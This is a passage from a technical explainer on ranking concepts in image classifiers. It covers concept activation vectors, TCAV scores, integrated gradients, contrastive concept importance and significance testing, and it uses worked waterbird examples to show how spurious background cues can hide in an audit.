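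Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. The accuracy of classifier-based CAVs fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, and that of pattern-based CAVs from 80.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Pattern-based CAVs were therefore no more robust to the change. This doesn't really contradict Pahde and colleagues, who had mostly added the concept artificially, so less of the surrounding scene came with it. Some of the drop may be because the edited pictures looked odd. However, accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 60.7% for CAVs trained with outlines of the objects and with the same weights at every position in the image.

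If a concept's vector is contaminated with another concept's direction, its place in the ranking may be due to the other concept. Suppose an auditor learns a vector for "hooked bill" from photographs of gulls at sea, and the vector is 0.8 of the true bill direction plus 0.6 of the water direction. If the waterbird logit has a sensitivity of 0.2 to bills and 1.0 to water, its sensitivity to this vector is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.76. "Hooked bill" then ranks near the top, mostly because of water. Because it is a core concept, the auditor wrongly concludes that the network is sound.

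The auditor can guard against this problem by showing the concept against many backgrounds and using the same backgrounds for the counterexamples. Adding more pictures helped the classifier-based CAVs of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, but hardly improved the accuracy of pattern-based ones, because these rely on averages, which one unusual picture, such as a gull in a car park, barely changes. A heat map of what the CAV responds to can also reveal the problem, as it did when the CAV responded to the corners of the sky.

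Imperfect CAVs can still be useful. In the same study, moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. That is good enough to show that a dog concept matters to dog classes, but it gives less assurance about whether bills or water should rank first.

### Choosing the layer

Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the same concepts at successive layers and compared their accuracy on held-out images. Colours were easy to detect throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the output. The usual explanation is that early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which later layers combine into objects. An auditor who suspects a colour cast or a printed texture can therefore look at an early layer, but needs a late one for a concept such as "boat"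 or "hand".

Detecting a concept at a layer doesn't show that the network uses it there. Kim and colleagues found that stripes influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while the association between "ping-pong ball" and a particular race became stronger towards the output. An audit of only the early layers or only the late ones could have underestimated one of these effects.

Fel and colleagues favour extracting concepts from the end of the network. They repeated their measurements after successive blocks of a ResNet-50, and both the extracted concepts and the importance scores tended to be best at the last block. The penultimate layer also makes scoring simpler because the logit is linear in that layer's activations, and they prove that several scoring methods are optimal there.

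The penultimate layer has drawbacks, though. A network like ResNet-50 produces it by averaging the last grid of activations over all positions, so the layer doesn't record where anything was. The auditor has to go back to the grid to see which part of the image a concept came from. The layer may also have lost fine distinctions, because activations of the same class tend to cluster together at the end of a network, which makes the classes easy to separate. By then, a waterbird's bill and the lake behind it may have merged into one direction that means "waterbird". The last layer shows how much a concept adds to the logit, but any interaction between concepts has already happened in earlier layers.

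Late layers can also give poor CAVs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where the "dog" vector did not clearly favour dog breeds, although dogs are, if anything, easier to detect there. They warn against choosing a layer by classifier accuracy alone. Repeating the audit at an intermediate layer is a precaution that takes little effort, and a spurious texture that shows up only there would still be worth investigating.

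### Giving extracted concepts names

A concept learned from examples has a name from the start, though the name may be wrong. An extracted concept is identified only by a number until someone looks at the images or patches with the highest coefficients and decides what they have in common.

The top images can mislead if the auditor looks only for confirmation. Stevens and colleagues found a concept in CLIP that responded to the Brazilian flag, the skyline of Rio de Janeiro and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then found a concept in DINOv2 that responded to the same Brazilian pictures. The name "Brazil" seemed to fit both concepts on these hand-picked pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated the DINOv2 concept most strongly were of lamps.

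Stevens and colleagues also tested names by changing the concepts' coefficients. When they reduced the coefficient of a concept they had named "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay, the network's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This supports the name better than a row of blue pictures does. But they acknowledge that finding such concepts still takes manual exploration.

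Concepts can also be chosen from a list of words. *SCoCCA* (2026) describes an earlier method, SpLiCE, whose concept vectors are CLIP's representations of the 15,000 most frequent one- and two-word expressions in a large collection of image captions. SpLiCE represents each image as a combination of a few of these concepts. Each concept already has a name, but the method requires a network that, like CLIP, represents text and images in the same space, and most image classifiers don't.

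*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary classifiers with a method called language-anchored decomposition. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" or "green eyes" for a cat. CLIP then estimates how well each phrase fits each part of each picture. The method draws a small red circle on the picture to direct CLIP to one part at a time. These scores are the coefficients U in A ≈ UVᵀ, where each row of A is now one position in an image. Ordinary NMF learns both U and V, but here U stays fixed and the algorithm learns only V, so each concept vector is tied to a phrase before fitting. For a new picture, the method keeps V fixed and estimates the coefficients from the classifier's activations, without CLIP.

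Akash and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet classes by removing the highest-ranked concepts and measuring how much the prediction worsened. Their method scored 0.902, where higher is better. The score fell to 0.507 when the algorithm learned U as well, and they conclude that the language does more than label the concepts. However, the gain is smaller compared with CRAFT, which uses NMF without any language and scored 0.808, and FACE, which fits unnamed concepts to the classifier's output, scored higher than their method at 0.939. Named concepts can evidently compete with unnamed ones, but it isn't clear that the names themselves improve the explanation.

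The vocabulary is the weak point in an audit. The language model lists things one would expect to see with a class, including some context, such as "crowd in the background" for a sports scene. It would be unlikely to include a line of text in the corner of a horse photograph. The decomposition would then have to leave the text out or spread its effect over the phrases in the vocabulary, and the auditor might take that effect as evidence that the classifier relies on "long mane".

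## Scoring a concept on each image and combining the scores over the class

To rank a set of concept vectors, the auditor scores every concept on every image, then combines each concept's scores into one score for the class. The methods chosen for scoring and combining can change which concept ranks first.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Writing an activation as a sum of concept vectors makes the logit a function h_y(u) of the concept coefficients, and gives each concept a sensitivity and a contribution:

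sensitivity = ∂h_y/∂u_k = ∇h_y(a) · v_k

contribution = u_k · ∂h_y/∂u_k

The contribution estimates how far the logit would fall if the concept were absent. The estimate is exact if the sensitivity stays constant as u_k decreases to 0.

Sensitivity depends on the length of the concept vector, which is arbitrary for an extracted concept. Doubling v_k and halving every u_k doubles the sensitivity but leaves the reconstruction and the contribution unchanged. Auditors who rank by sensitivity therefore usually give every vector a length of 1, as Kim and colleagues do.

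Concepts can still be ranked in the wrong order when their vectors are all scaled to length 1. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small network whose output is 0.1x₀ + x₁, so the second input matters ten times as much as the first. One hidden layer stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size, and a later layer scales it up again. At that hidden layer, the sensitivities to vectors of length 1 are 10 for x₀ and 1 for x₁, which is the wrong order. Such extreme scaling seems rare in trained networks, since Bai and colleagues found that different ways of normalising the vectors made almost no difference on a bird classifier.

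### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times coefficient can miss an important concept if the logit has stopped responding to it. Suppose that water raises the waterbird logit until its coefficient reaches 1, and that any further water has no effect:

h(u) = min(u, 1)

For an image with u = 2, the gradient is 0, so the contribution is 2 × 0 = 0, even though removing the water would lower the logit from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that plain gradients and gradient times input can both give important features a score of zero for this reason. In an audit, water could therefore score zero in the photographs that contain the most of it.

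Integrated gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that also produces pixel maps, deals with this by measuring the sensitivity at many points instead of one. Applied to concepts, it starts from a baseline u′, usually with every coefficient at zero, and moves in a straight line to the image's own coefficients:

IG_k(u) = (u_k − u′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂h_y/∂u_k (u′ + α(u − u′)) dα

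The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in the coefficient. In the example, the gradient is 1 as the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the effect of removing the water. In general, the scores of all the concepts add up to the logit at u minus the logit at the baseline, a property called completeness. Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points along the line.

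Integrated gradients and removal can still give different scores when either of two concepts is enough to saturate the logit. Suppose an image contains water and a sandy beach, each with a coefficient of 1, and the logit is h = min(u₁ + u₂, 1).

| Case | Gradient times coefficient | Integrated gradients from zero | Fall in the logit when one concept is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water alone, u = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
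| Water and beach, u₁ = u₂ = 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0 for either one |

Removing water and beach together lowers the logit by 1, but removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Integrated gradients divides the credit between them, which is more useful for a ranking.

A CAV learned from example images has no decomposition coefficient. Schrouff and colleagues therefore measure how far the activation has moved along the CAV from a baseline activation a′, and multiply this distance by the average sensitivity along the way. They point out that high sensitivity alone could accompany either a small rise in the predicted probability, from 0.90 to 0.92, or a large one, from 0.1 to 0.9. Their scores are not complete in the sense above, because a CAV covers only one direction of the activation.

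The baseline defines what it means for a concept to be absent. Schrouff and colleagues tried black images, white images and activations for which the network's output favours no class. They also tried moving the image's own activation back along the concept vector, to a′ = a − λv_k, which makes the score h_y(a) − h_y(a′). Black and white baselines gave consistent results on ImageNet, but the scores varied with the baseline on simple drawings of coloured bars. A baseline with no concepts is convenient, but probably no photograph would produce that activation.

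### Why the methods agree at the penultimate layer

At the penultimate layer, the logit is linear in the coefficients:

h_y(u) = b_y + u_1(w_y · v_1) + … + u_K(w_y · v_K)

The sensitivity to concept k is w_y · v_k, the concept's weight. Integrated gradients averages this sensitivity along a line from zero, but the sensitivity is the same everywhere, so the result is u_k(w_y · v_k), the same as gradient times coefficient. (Fel and colleagues' appendix gives half this value for integrated gradients, apparently by mistake, but a constant factor doesn't affect the ranking.) Setting u_k to zero also lowers the logit by u_k(w_y · v_k). RISE, which averages the logit over random maskings of the other concepts, gives half this amount plus a constant that is the same for every concept. All four methods therefore rank the concepts in an image identically.

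Fel and colleagues prove that these four methods are optimal at this layer by three measures. C-Deletion sets the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked concept, and records the logit after each step. The logit falls quickly if the ranking is good. C-Insertion starts with all the coefficients at zero and restores them, and the logit rises quickly if the ranking is good. C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and calculates the correlation between the fall in the logit and the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

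The theorems hold because concepts do not interact in a linear layer. Removing several concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, whatever else is in the image. For any number of removals, removing the concepts with the largest contributions therefore lowers the logit the most, and the same reasoning applies to restoring them. For C-μFidelity, the sum of the scores equals the fall in the logit, up to a constant factor and offset, so the correlation is exactly 1. In an earlier layer, the effect of removing water may depend on whether a beach is present, so these conclusions do not follow.

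Plain sensitivity is not optimal because it leaves out the coefficient. The gradient is constant here, so SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies, gives the same scores as plain sensitivity. A related method that uses the variance of those gradients scores every concept zero.

The theorems establish optimality only in a narrow sense. The three measures are based on the effect of setting coefficients to zero, and in a linear layer the contribution is by definition the size of that effect. The theorems also use the logit computed from the reconstructed activation, so a ranking can be optimal by these measures and still miss a spurious cue that the concepts do not cover.

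### Concepts that are not linear directions

Some concepts may not correspond to a fixed direction. Suppose a layer represents brightness along one direction, with grey in the middle. Moving along this direction makes a dark bird greyer but a pale bird less grey, so no single vector points towards grey for both.

Bai and colleagues handle such cases by representing the concept as a function c(a), usually a second network that predicts the concept from the activation. They want to know how much the logit changes per unit of change in the concept. If the activation were a single number, this would be a ratio of two derivatives:

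dh_y/dc = (dh_y/da) / (dc/da)

A real activation has many entries, and infinitely many small changes to it would raise c by the same amount. Some of these also change things unrelated to the concept, such as a bird's shape when the concept is its colour. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest change that works, which is along the gradient of c. Raising c by one unit in this way moves the activation by ∇c(a)/‖∇c(a)‖², and the resulting rate of change of the logit is the concept gradient:

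CG(a) = ∇h_y(a) · ∇c(a) / ‖∇c(a)‖²

If the concept is linear, c(a) = v_k · a, then ∇c is v_k for every image, and the formula gives the ordinary sensitivity apart from a factor that depends on the length of v_k. If the concept is not linear, the direction of ∇c varies from image to image. For grey, it would point towards more brightness in a dark image and less in a pale one.

To obtain c, Bai and colleagues retrain a copy of the classifier to predict concept labels. They first tested the method on a small network whose output depended on two concepts, each a sine function of an input, so the true derivatives were known. The mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for CAVs at the best layer. They then used photographs of 200 bird species labelled for 112 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. They ranked the attributes for each photograph and measured the share of its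 labelled attributes that were in the top 30. For a ResNet-50, this share was 97.8% with concept gradients and 61.5% with CAVs, and two other networks gave similar results.

The bird experiment is less relevant to spurious cues than these figures suggest. Bai and colleagues treat the labels, which describe what a species typically looks like, as the ground truth for which concepts matter. If a network used the sea to recognise gulls, a ranking that put bills and wings first would score higher on this test than one that correctly put the sea first. The experiment shows that the non-linear concept models identify a bird's attributes much better than linear ones do, but it does not establish which attributes the classifier relies on.

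Concept gradients can also score several concepts jointly, but this works badly when the concepts overlap. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is y = x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Both concepts are positively associated with the output, but y = 10c₁ − 9c₀, so c₀ gets a large negative score. On the bird photographs, joint scoring lowered the share of labelled attributes in the top 30 from 98% to 31% for one network. The method therefore works best on one concept at a time.

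### From image scores to a class-level score

Kim and colleagues' class-level score, which they used in the caption experiment, is the share of images with a positive sensitivity. It is known as the TCAV score, after their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors:

TCAV_k = (number of images with ∇h_y(a) · v_k > 0) / (number of images)

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which a score near 1 means the concept shifts images towards the class, a low score means it shifts them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The sensitivities have no natural scale, so using only their sign makes scores easy to compare across concepts and layers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead.

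Ignoring the size of the sensitivity matters most at the penultimate layer. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 there, because the sensitivity is the same for every image and so is positive either for all of them or for none. Fel and colleagues recommend this layer for scoring contributions, but it is where the TCAV score is least able to rank concepts.

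Aslam and colleagues see this mainly as a way to save time, because multiplying two vectors once replaces a pass through the network for every image. They propose using the penultimate layer as a stand-in for the few layers before it. Agreement between its scores and those from layers up to four earlier was mostly above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0.75 means an average difference of 0.25. This may be close enough to decide whether a concept counts for or against a class, but not to rank many concepts that all score exactly 1.

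A concept that the network barely uses can also receive an extreme TCAV score. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell vertical from horizontal bars, which were red or green independently of their orientation. The network classified all test images correctly. Its sensitivities to colour were small but mostly had the same sign, so colour was significant under the TCAV test in two of the three layers. Averaging the integrated scores instead gave colour a score near zero and orientation a clearly positive one.

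The choice of score also affected what Schrouff and colleagues concluded about possible bias in an ImageNet network. For the class "basketball", the TCAV score was 1 for each of the concepts ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.85 for the players' perceived gender and 0.91 for their perceived race. The ball had the highest mean integrated score, followed by the hoop, then the floor and jersey. The integrated scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained with shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased, but the TCAV scores alone would have given an auditor little reason to rank gender and race far below the jersey.

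As a compromise, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, Φ(α × sensitivity), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about a half instead of flipping between 0 and 1, which would make the ranking less reliable. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, while a very small α makes Φ nearly a straight line, so the ranking approaches that of the mean sensitivity.

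Other rules combine contributions instead of votes, most commonly by taking their mean. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) also uses the mean absolute value, which prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. For text classifiers, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum, so a concept ranks high if it has a large contribution in even one text.

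Fel and colleagues define a concept's prevalence as how often it has the largest score in an image, and its reliability as the network's accuracy on the images where it does. For the class "lemon", accuracy was only 40% on images where the highest-scoring concept was a pile of round, yellow objects.

### A worked example

Five invented photographs of waterbirds show how the rules differ. Four of the birds are on water, and the fifth is in front of a bamboo forest. The layer is the penultimate one. In the waterbird logit, the bird's bill has a weight of +2, water has +1.5 and bamboo has −1, and the constant b_y is zero.

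| Concept | Weight | Coefficients in images 1 to 5 | Contributions in images 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | +2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Water | +1.5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Bamboo | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −3 |
| Waterbird logit | | | 5, 5, 5, 5, −1 |

The class-level scores are then as follows.

| Rule | Bill | Water | Bamboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
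| Gradual vote with α = 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Mean contribution | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Mean absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Maximum contribution | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Images where the concept has the largest positive contribution | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The TCAV score is the same for bill and water, so the auditor learns only that both count towards "waterbird". Bamboo would still score 0 if none of the photographs contained any, because the score depends only on the weight. The gradual vote ranks the bill above water because the bill has the larger weight. Like the TCAV score, it leaves out the coefficients, so it doesn't reflect that most of the images contain twice as much water as bill.

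The mean contribution puts water first, as an auditor looking for spurious cues would want. But it makes bamboo look unimportant, even though bamboo lowers the logit by 3 in image five, as much as water raises it in the others. The mean absolute value also makes bamboo look unimportant, and it loses the sign, so bamboo could be mistaken for weak evidence in favour of "waterbird". The mean absolute value is more useful at an earlier layer, where the sensitivity may change sign from image to image. A concept that adds 2 to the logit in half the images and subtracts 2 in the rest has a mean of 0 but a mean absolute value of 2.

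The maximum is useful for finding rare cues. It would rank the source tag, which has a large effect in a fifth of the horse images, above the rider, which has a small effect in all of them, while the mean ranks the rider higher. But with the maximum, a single odd photograph can determine a concept's rank. The maximum also misses bamboo, because a concept that only lowers the logit can't score above zero.

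None of the rules fully explains image five. Its logit is 6 lower than the others, and bamboo accounts for only half of the difference. The other half is due to the missing water, which contributes zero in this image, as a concept with no influence would. To notice the loss, the auditor would have to compare the image with the rest of the class, where water contributes 3.

### Which images to include

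Kim et al. compute the TCAV score over all images labelled as the class, while Visser et al. and Poché et al. use the images that the model predicts to be in the class. When Schrouff et al. tested their scores, they used only images that were both labelled and predicted as the class, so that the classifier's mistakes would not affect the comparison of scoring methods.

The choice between labelled and predicted waterbirds determines which mistakes can influence the ranking. If the network classifies image five as a landbird, restricting the example to predicted waterbirds removes that image. Water's mean contribution then rises from 2.4 to 3.0, the bill's stays at 2.0, and bamboo's becomes zero. But the predicted set also includes any landbirds that the network mistook for waterbirds because of the water behind them, which the labelled set leaves out. An auditor can compute and compare both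 rankings. Vitry and colleagues use misclassified images to find the concepts responsible for the errors.

The ranking also depends on the mix of images, even if the network stays the same. Suppose water contributes 3 to every waterbird photograph with a water background and nothing to the rest, while the bill always contributes 2. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so water's mean contribution is 2.85 and it ranks above the bill. In the test set, only 50% are on water, so water's mean contribution falls to 1.5 and the bill ranks first. A high rank for a core concept on a balanced audit set is therefore weak evidence that the network makes little use of the background.

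### Which output to differentiate

The scores so far explain a class logit, but an auditor could also differentiate the class's predicted probability. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) does this for a network that processes concepts as the nodes of a graph. It takes the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each number describing a concept, then ranks concepts by the sum of the absolute values of these derivatives. Because of the absolute values, a concept that counts strongly against the predicted class can rank as high as one that supports it.

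Probabilities also bring back saturation. With two classes, y and a rival r, the derivative of the probability p_y is

∂p_y/∂u_k = p_y(1 − p_y) × ∂(h_y − h_r)/∂u_k

The factor p_y(1 − p_y) is 0.25 when p_y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p_y is 0.99. In an average over the class, an image with p_y = 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with p_y = 0.99. If a spurious cue pushes p_y close to 1, its effect would be hard to see in the images where it is strongest. Using logits instead of probabilities avoids this problem, at least at the penultimate layer.

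A logit has a different weakness, because a concept can raise the logits of several classes at once. The prediction depends only on the differences between logits, so a concept that raises them all equally does not change it. This is a reason to differentiate the margin h_y − h_r over a rival class r instead.

Suppose that in the example the bill has a weight of +1.5 in the landbird logit, since landbirds also have bills, while water has −0.5 and bamboo +1. The weights for the margin are then 0.5 for the bill, 2 for water and −2 for bamboo, and the mean contributions to the margin are 0.5, 3.2 and −1.2. The bill was a close second for the logit but has the smallest effect of the three on the margin, because it helps the network to recognise a bird but does little to show which kind. Water's lead over the bill grows from 0.4 for the logit to 2.7 for the margin.

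Visser and colleagues developed this approach in July 2026, under the name contrastive concept importance. They apply integrated gradients to the margin, starting from zero. Since they work at the penultimate layer, the score for a concept is simply its coefficient times the difference between its weights in the two logits:

CCI_k = u_k(w_y − w_r) · v_k

They used NMF to extract ten concepts for each class of an ImageNet network, and first looked at beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One of the beagle concepts counted strongly in favour of the foxhound. Another was important for the beagle logit but made much less difference to the choice between the two breeds. An ordinary ranking would list both only as important for beagles.

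The score also splits into the concept's effect on the target logit and its effect on the rival logit. In the waterbird example, the bill adds 2 to the waterbird logit and 1.5 to the landbird logit, which leaves a score of 0.5. Visser and colleagues found the same pattern for beagles and foxhounds, where several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. The network tells beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks apart more easily, and for that pair more of the concepts raised the beagle logit without raising the ridgeback logit much. This may help explain why the network confuses beagles with foxhounds more than with ridgebacks.

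Visser and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top two concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes and measuring the change in the margin. Removing the top contrastive concepts moved the margin further in the expected direction than removing random ones. The advantage over an ordinary class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival, partly because an ordinary ranking isn't designed to find them. They also advise caution about the exact size of the scores, since the NMF reconstruction loses information.

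Even a contrastive ranking may not isolate what separates two similar classes. When Visser and colleagues removed the concepts ranked highest for beagle against foxhound, the network's general preference for dogs over other things also changed considerably. As they chose rival classes further from the target class, the effect became more specific to the pair. They found this pattern for 12 target classes.

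The choice of rival class can also hide a spurious cue. If an ImageNet network uses the sea to recognise both gulls and albatrosses, the sea may cancel out of the margin between them, though it would contribute strongly to the margin between gulls and crows. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on backgrounds should therefore include a rival that usually appears against a different one. The logit ranking remains useful for cues that many classes share.

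### Ranking by activation alone

An even simpler method leaves out the gradient and ranks concepts by how strongly they are present in images of the class. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, does this with the concepts of a sparse autoencoder trained on a small ResNet that distinguishes ten ImageNet classes. He averages each coefficient over the images of a class and ranks the concepts by the absolute value of the average. The coefficients can be negative, so a concept whose coefficient varies in sign across the images tends to have an average near zero.

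In the waterbird example, the mean coefficients are 1.0 for the bill, 1.6 for water and 0.6 for bamboo. They give the same order as the mean absolute contributions, but only because the weights are of similar size. If every photograph also contained sky with a coefficient of 3 and a weight of zero, sky would rank first, although removing it would not change the class score. The mean coefficients also make bamboo look like a typical feature of waterbirds, without showing that it lowers the class score.

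Flovik presents the ranking as a heuristic and checks the leading concepts by editing the network. Suppressing the top concept for "church" in the final layer's weights reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. Mean activation evidently worked well here, probably because each class had one dominant concept that was largely specific to that class. On a dataset with 100 classes, more concepts were shared between classes, and the edits had somewhat larger side effects.

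One concept in the smaller dataset, which responded to towers, shows how activation and use can differ. It was often active both for churches and for old petrol pumps shaped like columns. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, presumably because the network could still recognise a church by other features, such as stained glass. Suppressing it also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and strengthening it had the opposite effect, so towers apparently count against "chain saw". A ranking of the concepts most active in chain saw images would probably omit towers, but the gradient of the chain saw logit could reveal their negative effect.

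## Checking that a ranking is stable

The order of a ranking computed only once may be due to chance. A CAV depends on which concept pictures and random counterexamples the auditor used, and the class-level score also depends on which images of the class the auditor scored. Extraction methods such as sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, so they can produce different concepts each time. The auditor can measure each effect by changing one of these factors at a time and recomputing the ranking.

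In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau tested a small network that predicts income from census data. When they varied the random initialization of the linear classifier that learns the CAV, the results hardly changed. They concluded that most of the variation comes from the choice of random counterexamples.

### The original significance test

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. Each CAV gives one TCAV score, and a two-sided t-test compares the average score with 0.5, which would indicate no consistent effect. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They count two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

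In one layer of an ImageNet network, "dotted" scored high for the class "zebra". The CAVs in that layer failed the test, and "striped" was the most important concept in every result that passed.

A concept passes if its average score is further from 0.5 than the choice of counterexamples would easily explain, but the difference may still be small. Suppose 500 scores have an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√500 ≈ 0.018, which gives t ≈ 2.8 and p ≈ 0.005, so the concept passes at 0.025 but fails at 0.001, the corrected threshold for an audit of 50 concepts. With 2,000 runs and the same average and standard deviation, it would pass at 0.001 too, even though the network would be using the concept no more than before. The test compares each concept's average with 0.5, not with the averages of other concepts, so it can't establish their order.

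A stable score can also reflect the wrong concept. If the vector for "hooked bill" partly encodes water, it will do so in every run, and all 500 scores could be high because of the water.

### Why more pictures may not settle the score

The effect of the random counterexamples is easiest to calculate when the CAV is a difference of means. If the concept pictures stay the same, only the mean of the N random pictures varies between runs. The mean of N independent draws has 1/N of the variance of a single draw, so

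total variance of v = V_r / N

Here V_r is the variance of one random picture's activation, summed over its entries. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of CAVs from logistic regression also falls as 1/N once N is large. They computed 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, for networks that process images, tables, text, or images and text together. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for all of these networks.

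The sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a gradient that stays the same between runs, so its variance falls as 1/N too. But the TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity. If an image's sensitivity would be zero with unlimited pictures, the estimate from a limited number is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below zero. The image therefore counts as 1 or 0 in the score with equal probability, and the variance of that value is ½ × ½ = 0.25, however large N is.

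Averaging over many such images does not remove this variation, because they share the same CAV and the signs of their sensitivities can flip together. At the penultimate layer, where every image has the same sensitivity, the score jumps between 0 and 1. If the true sensitivity is small but not zero, the signs settle given enough pictures, but that may be far more than the auditor has.

This matters more in some cases than in others. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance of the TCAV scores, so b estimates the variance that remains when N is very large. For stripes, zigzags and dots in one layer of a ResNet-50, b was 0.0013, or a standard deviation of about 0.04. In one layer of a text classifier, b was 0.023, or a standard deviation of 0.15, which is enough to reorder many concepts.

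Adding random pictures also can't make up for a shortage of concept pictures. If the M concept pictures are a random sample too, a formula from Schnoor and colleagues gives

total variance of v = V_c / M + V_r / N

where V_c is the variance of one concept picture's activation. The collection of concept pictures that Wenkmann and Garreau used has about 50 per concept. If V_c and V_r are equal and M is 50, increasing N from 50 to 5,000 only halves the variance.

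A meaningless concept can pass the significance test because the test uses the same concept pictures in every run. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random pictures. Their mean activation differs by chance from the mean of all pictures, and this difference is part of all 500 CAVs. With 50 counterexamples per run, it typically shifts the sensitivity by about as much as the sensitivity varies between runs. If the shift is exactly one standard deviation, the sensitivity has the same sign in 84% of runs, and the concept easily passes. The auditor can guard against this by also redrawing the concept pictures for each run, or by comparing the concept's scores with those of several sets of random pictures.

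### Averaging over several CAVs

The TCAV scores from Kim and colleagues' repeated runs can also be averaged, a method called Multi-TCAV. It splits the random pictures into s separate batches, learns a CAV from each and averages the s scores. For batches of a given size, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several modest batches for a stable TCAV score, but a single large batch for a stable CAV.

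Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split the pictures into batches. With a fixed number of pictures, more batches means fewer pictures in each, which makes each CAV noisier and pulls the expected score towards 0.5. They proposed α-TCAV in May 2026 to get a steadier score from one CAV learned from all the pictures.

### Deriving α-TCAV

The sensitivity of image i is S_i = ∇h_y(a_i) · v. The first step is the gradual vote Φ(αS_i), which is about 1/2 when S_i is near zero.

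How close to zero is "near" depends on how precisely the pictures determine S_i. If C is the covariance matrix of the CAV, the variance of S_i is

τ_i² = ∇h_y(a_i)ᵀ C ∇h_y(a_i)

For a difference of means, C is the covariance matrix of the concept activations divided by M, plus the covariance matrix of the random activations divided by N. The auditor can estimate both from the images already collected, without retraining anything. Each image needs its own τ_i because gradients may differ between images. The spread of the sensitivities across the class can't replace τ_i, since images can differ in their true sensitivity even when the CAV is known exactly.

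The method then divides each sensitivity by its standard deviation and averages the votes over the m images of the class:

α-TCAV = (1/m) × [Φ(κS_1/τ_1) + … + Φ(κS_m/τ_m)]

The number κ sets the sharpness of the vote, and Schnoor and colleagues derive two choices for it.

With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that μ_i, the sensitivity that unlimited pictures would give, is positive. This assumes that S_i is normally distributed around μ_i with standard deviation τ_i, and that all values of μ_i were equally plausible beforehand. After observing S_i, the auditor's uncertainty about μ_i is then a normal distribution around S_i with the same standard deviation, so the probability that μ_i is positive is Φ(S_i/τ_i). The class score is the average of these probabilities.

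When κ = 1/√(s − 1), the gradual vote gives the same expected score as Multi-TCAV with s batches. Each batch has 1/s of the pictures, so the standard deviation of its sensitivity is √s × τ_i, and its expected vote is Φ(μ_i/(√s τ_i)). The expected value of the gradual vote is Φ(κμ_i/(τ_i√(1 + κ²))). The two are equal when κ²/(1 + κ²) = 1/s, which gives κ = 1/√(s − 1). Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under the normal model, the variance of this score is never larger than Multi-TCAV's. For a neutral concept, it is about a third lower.

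### A near-neutral concept

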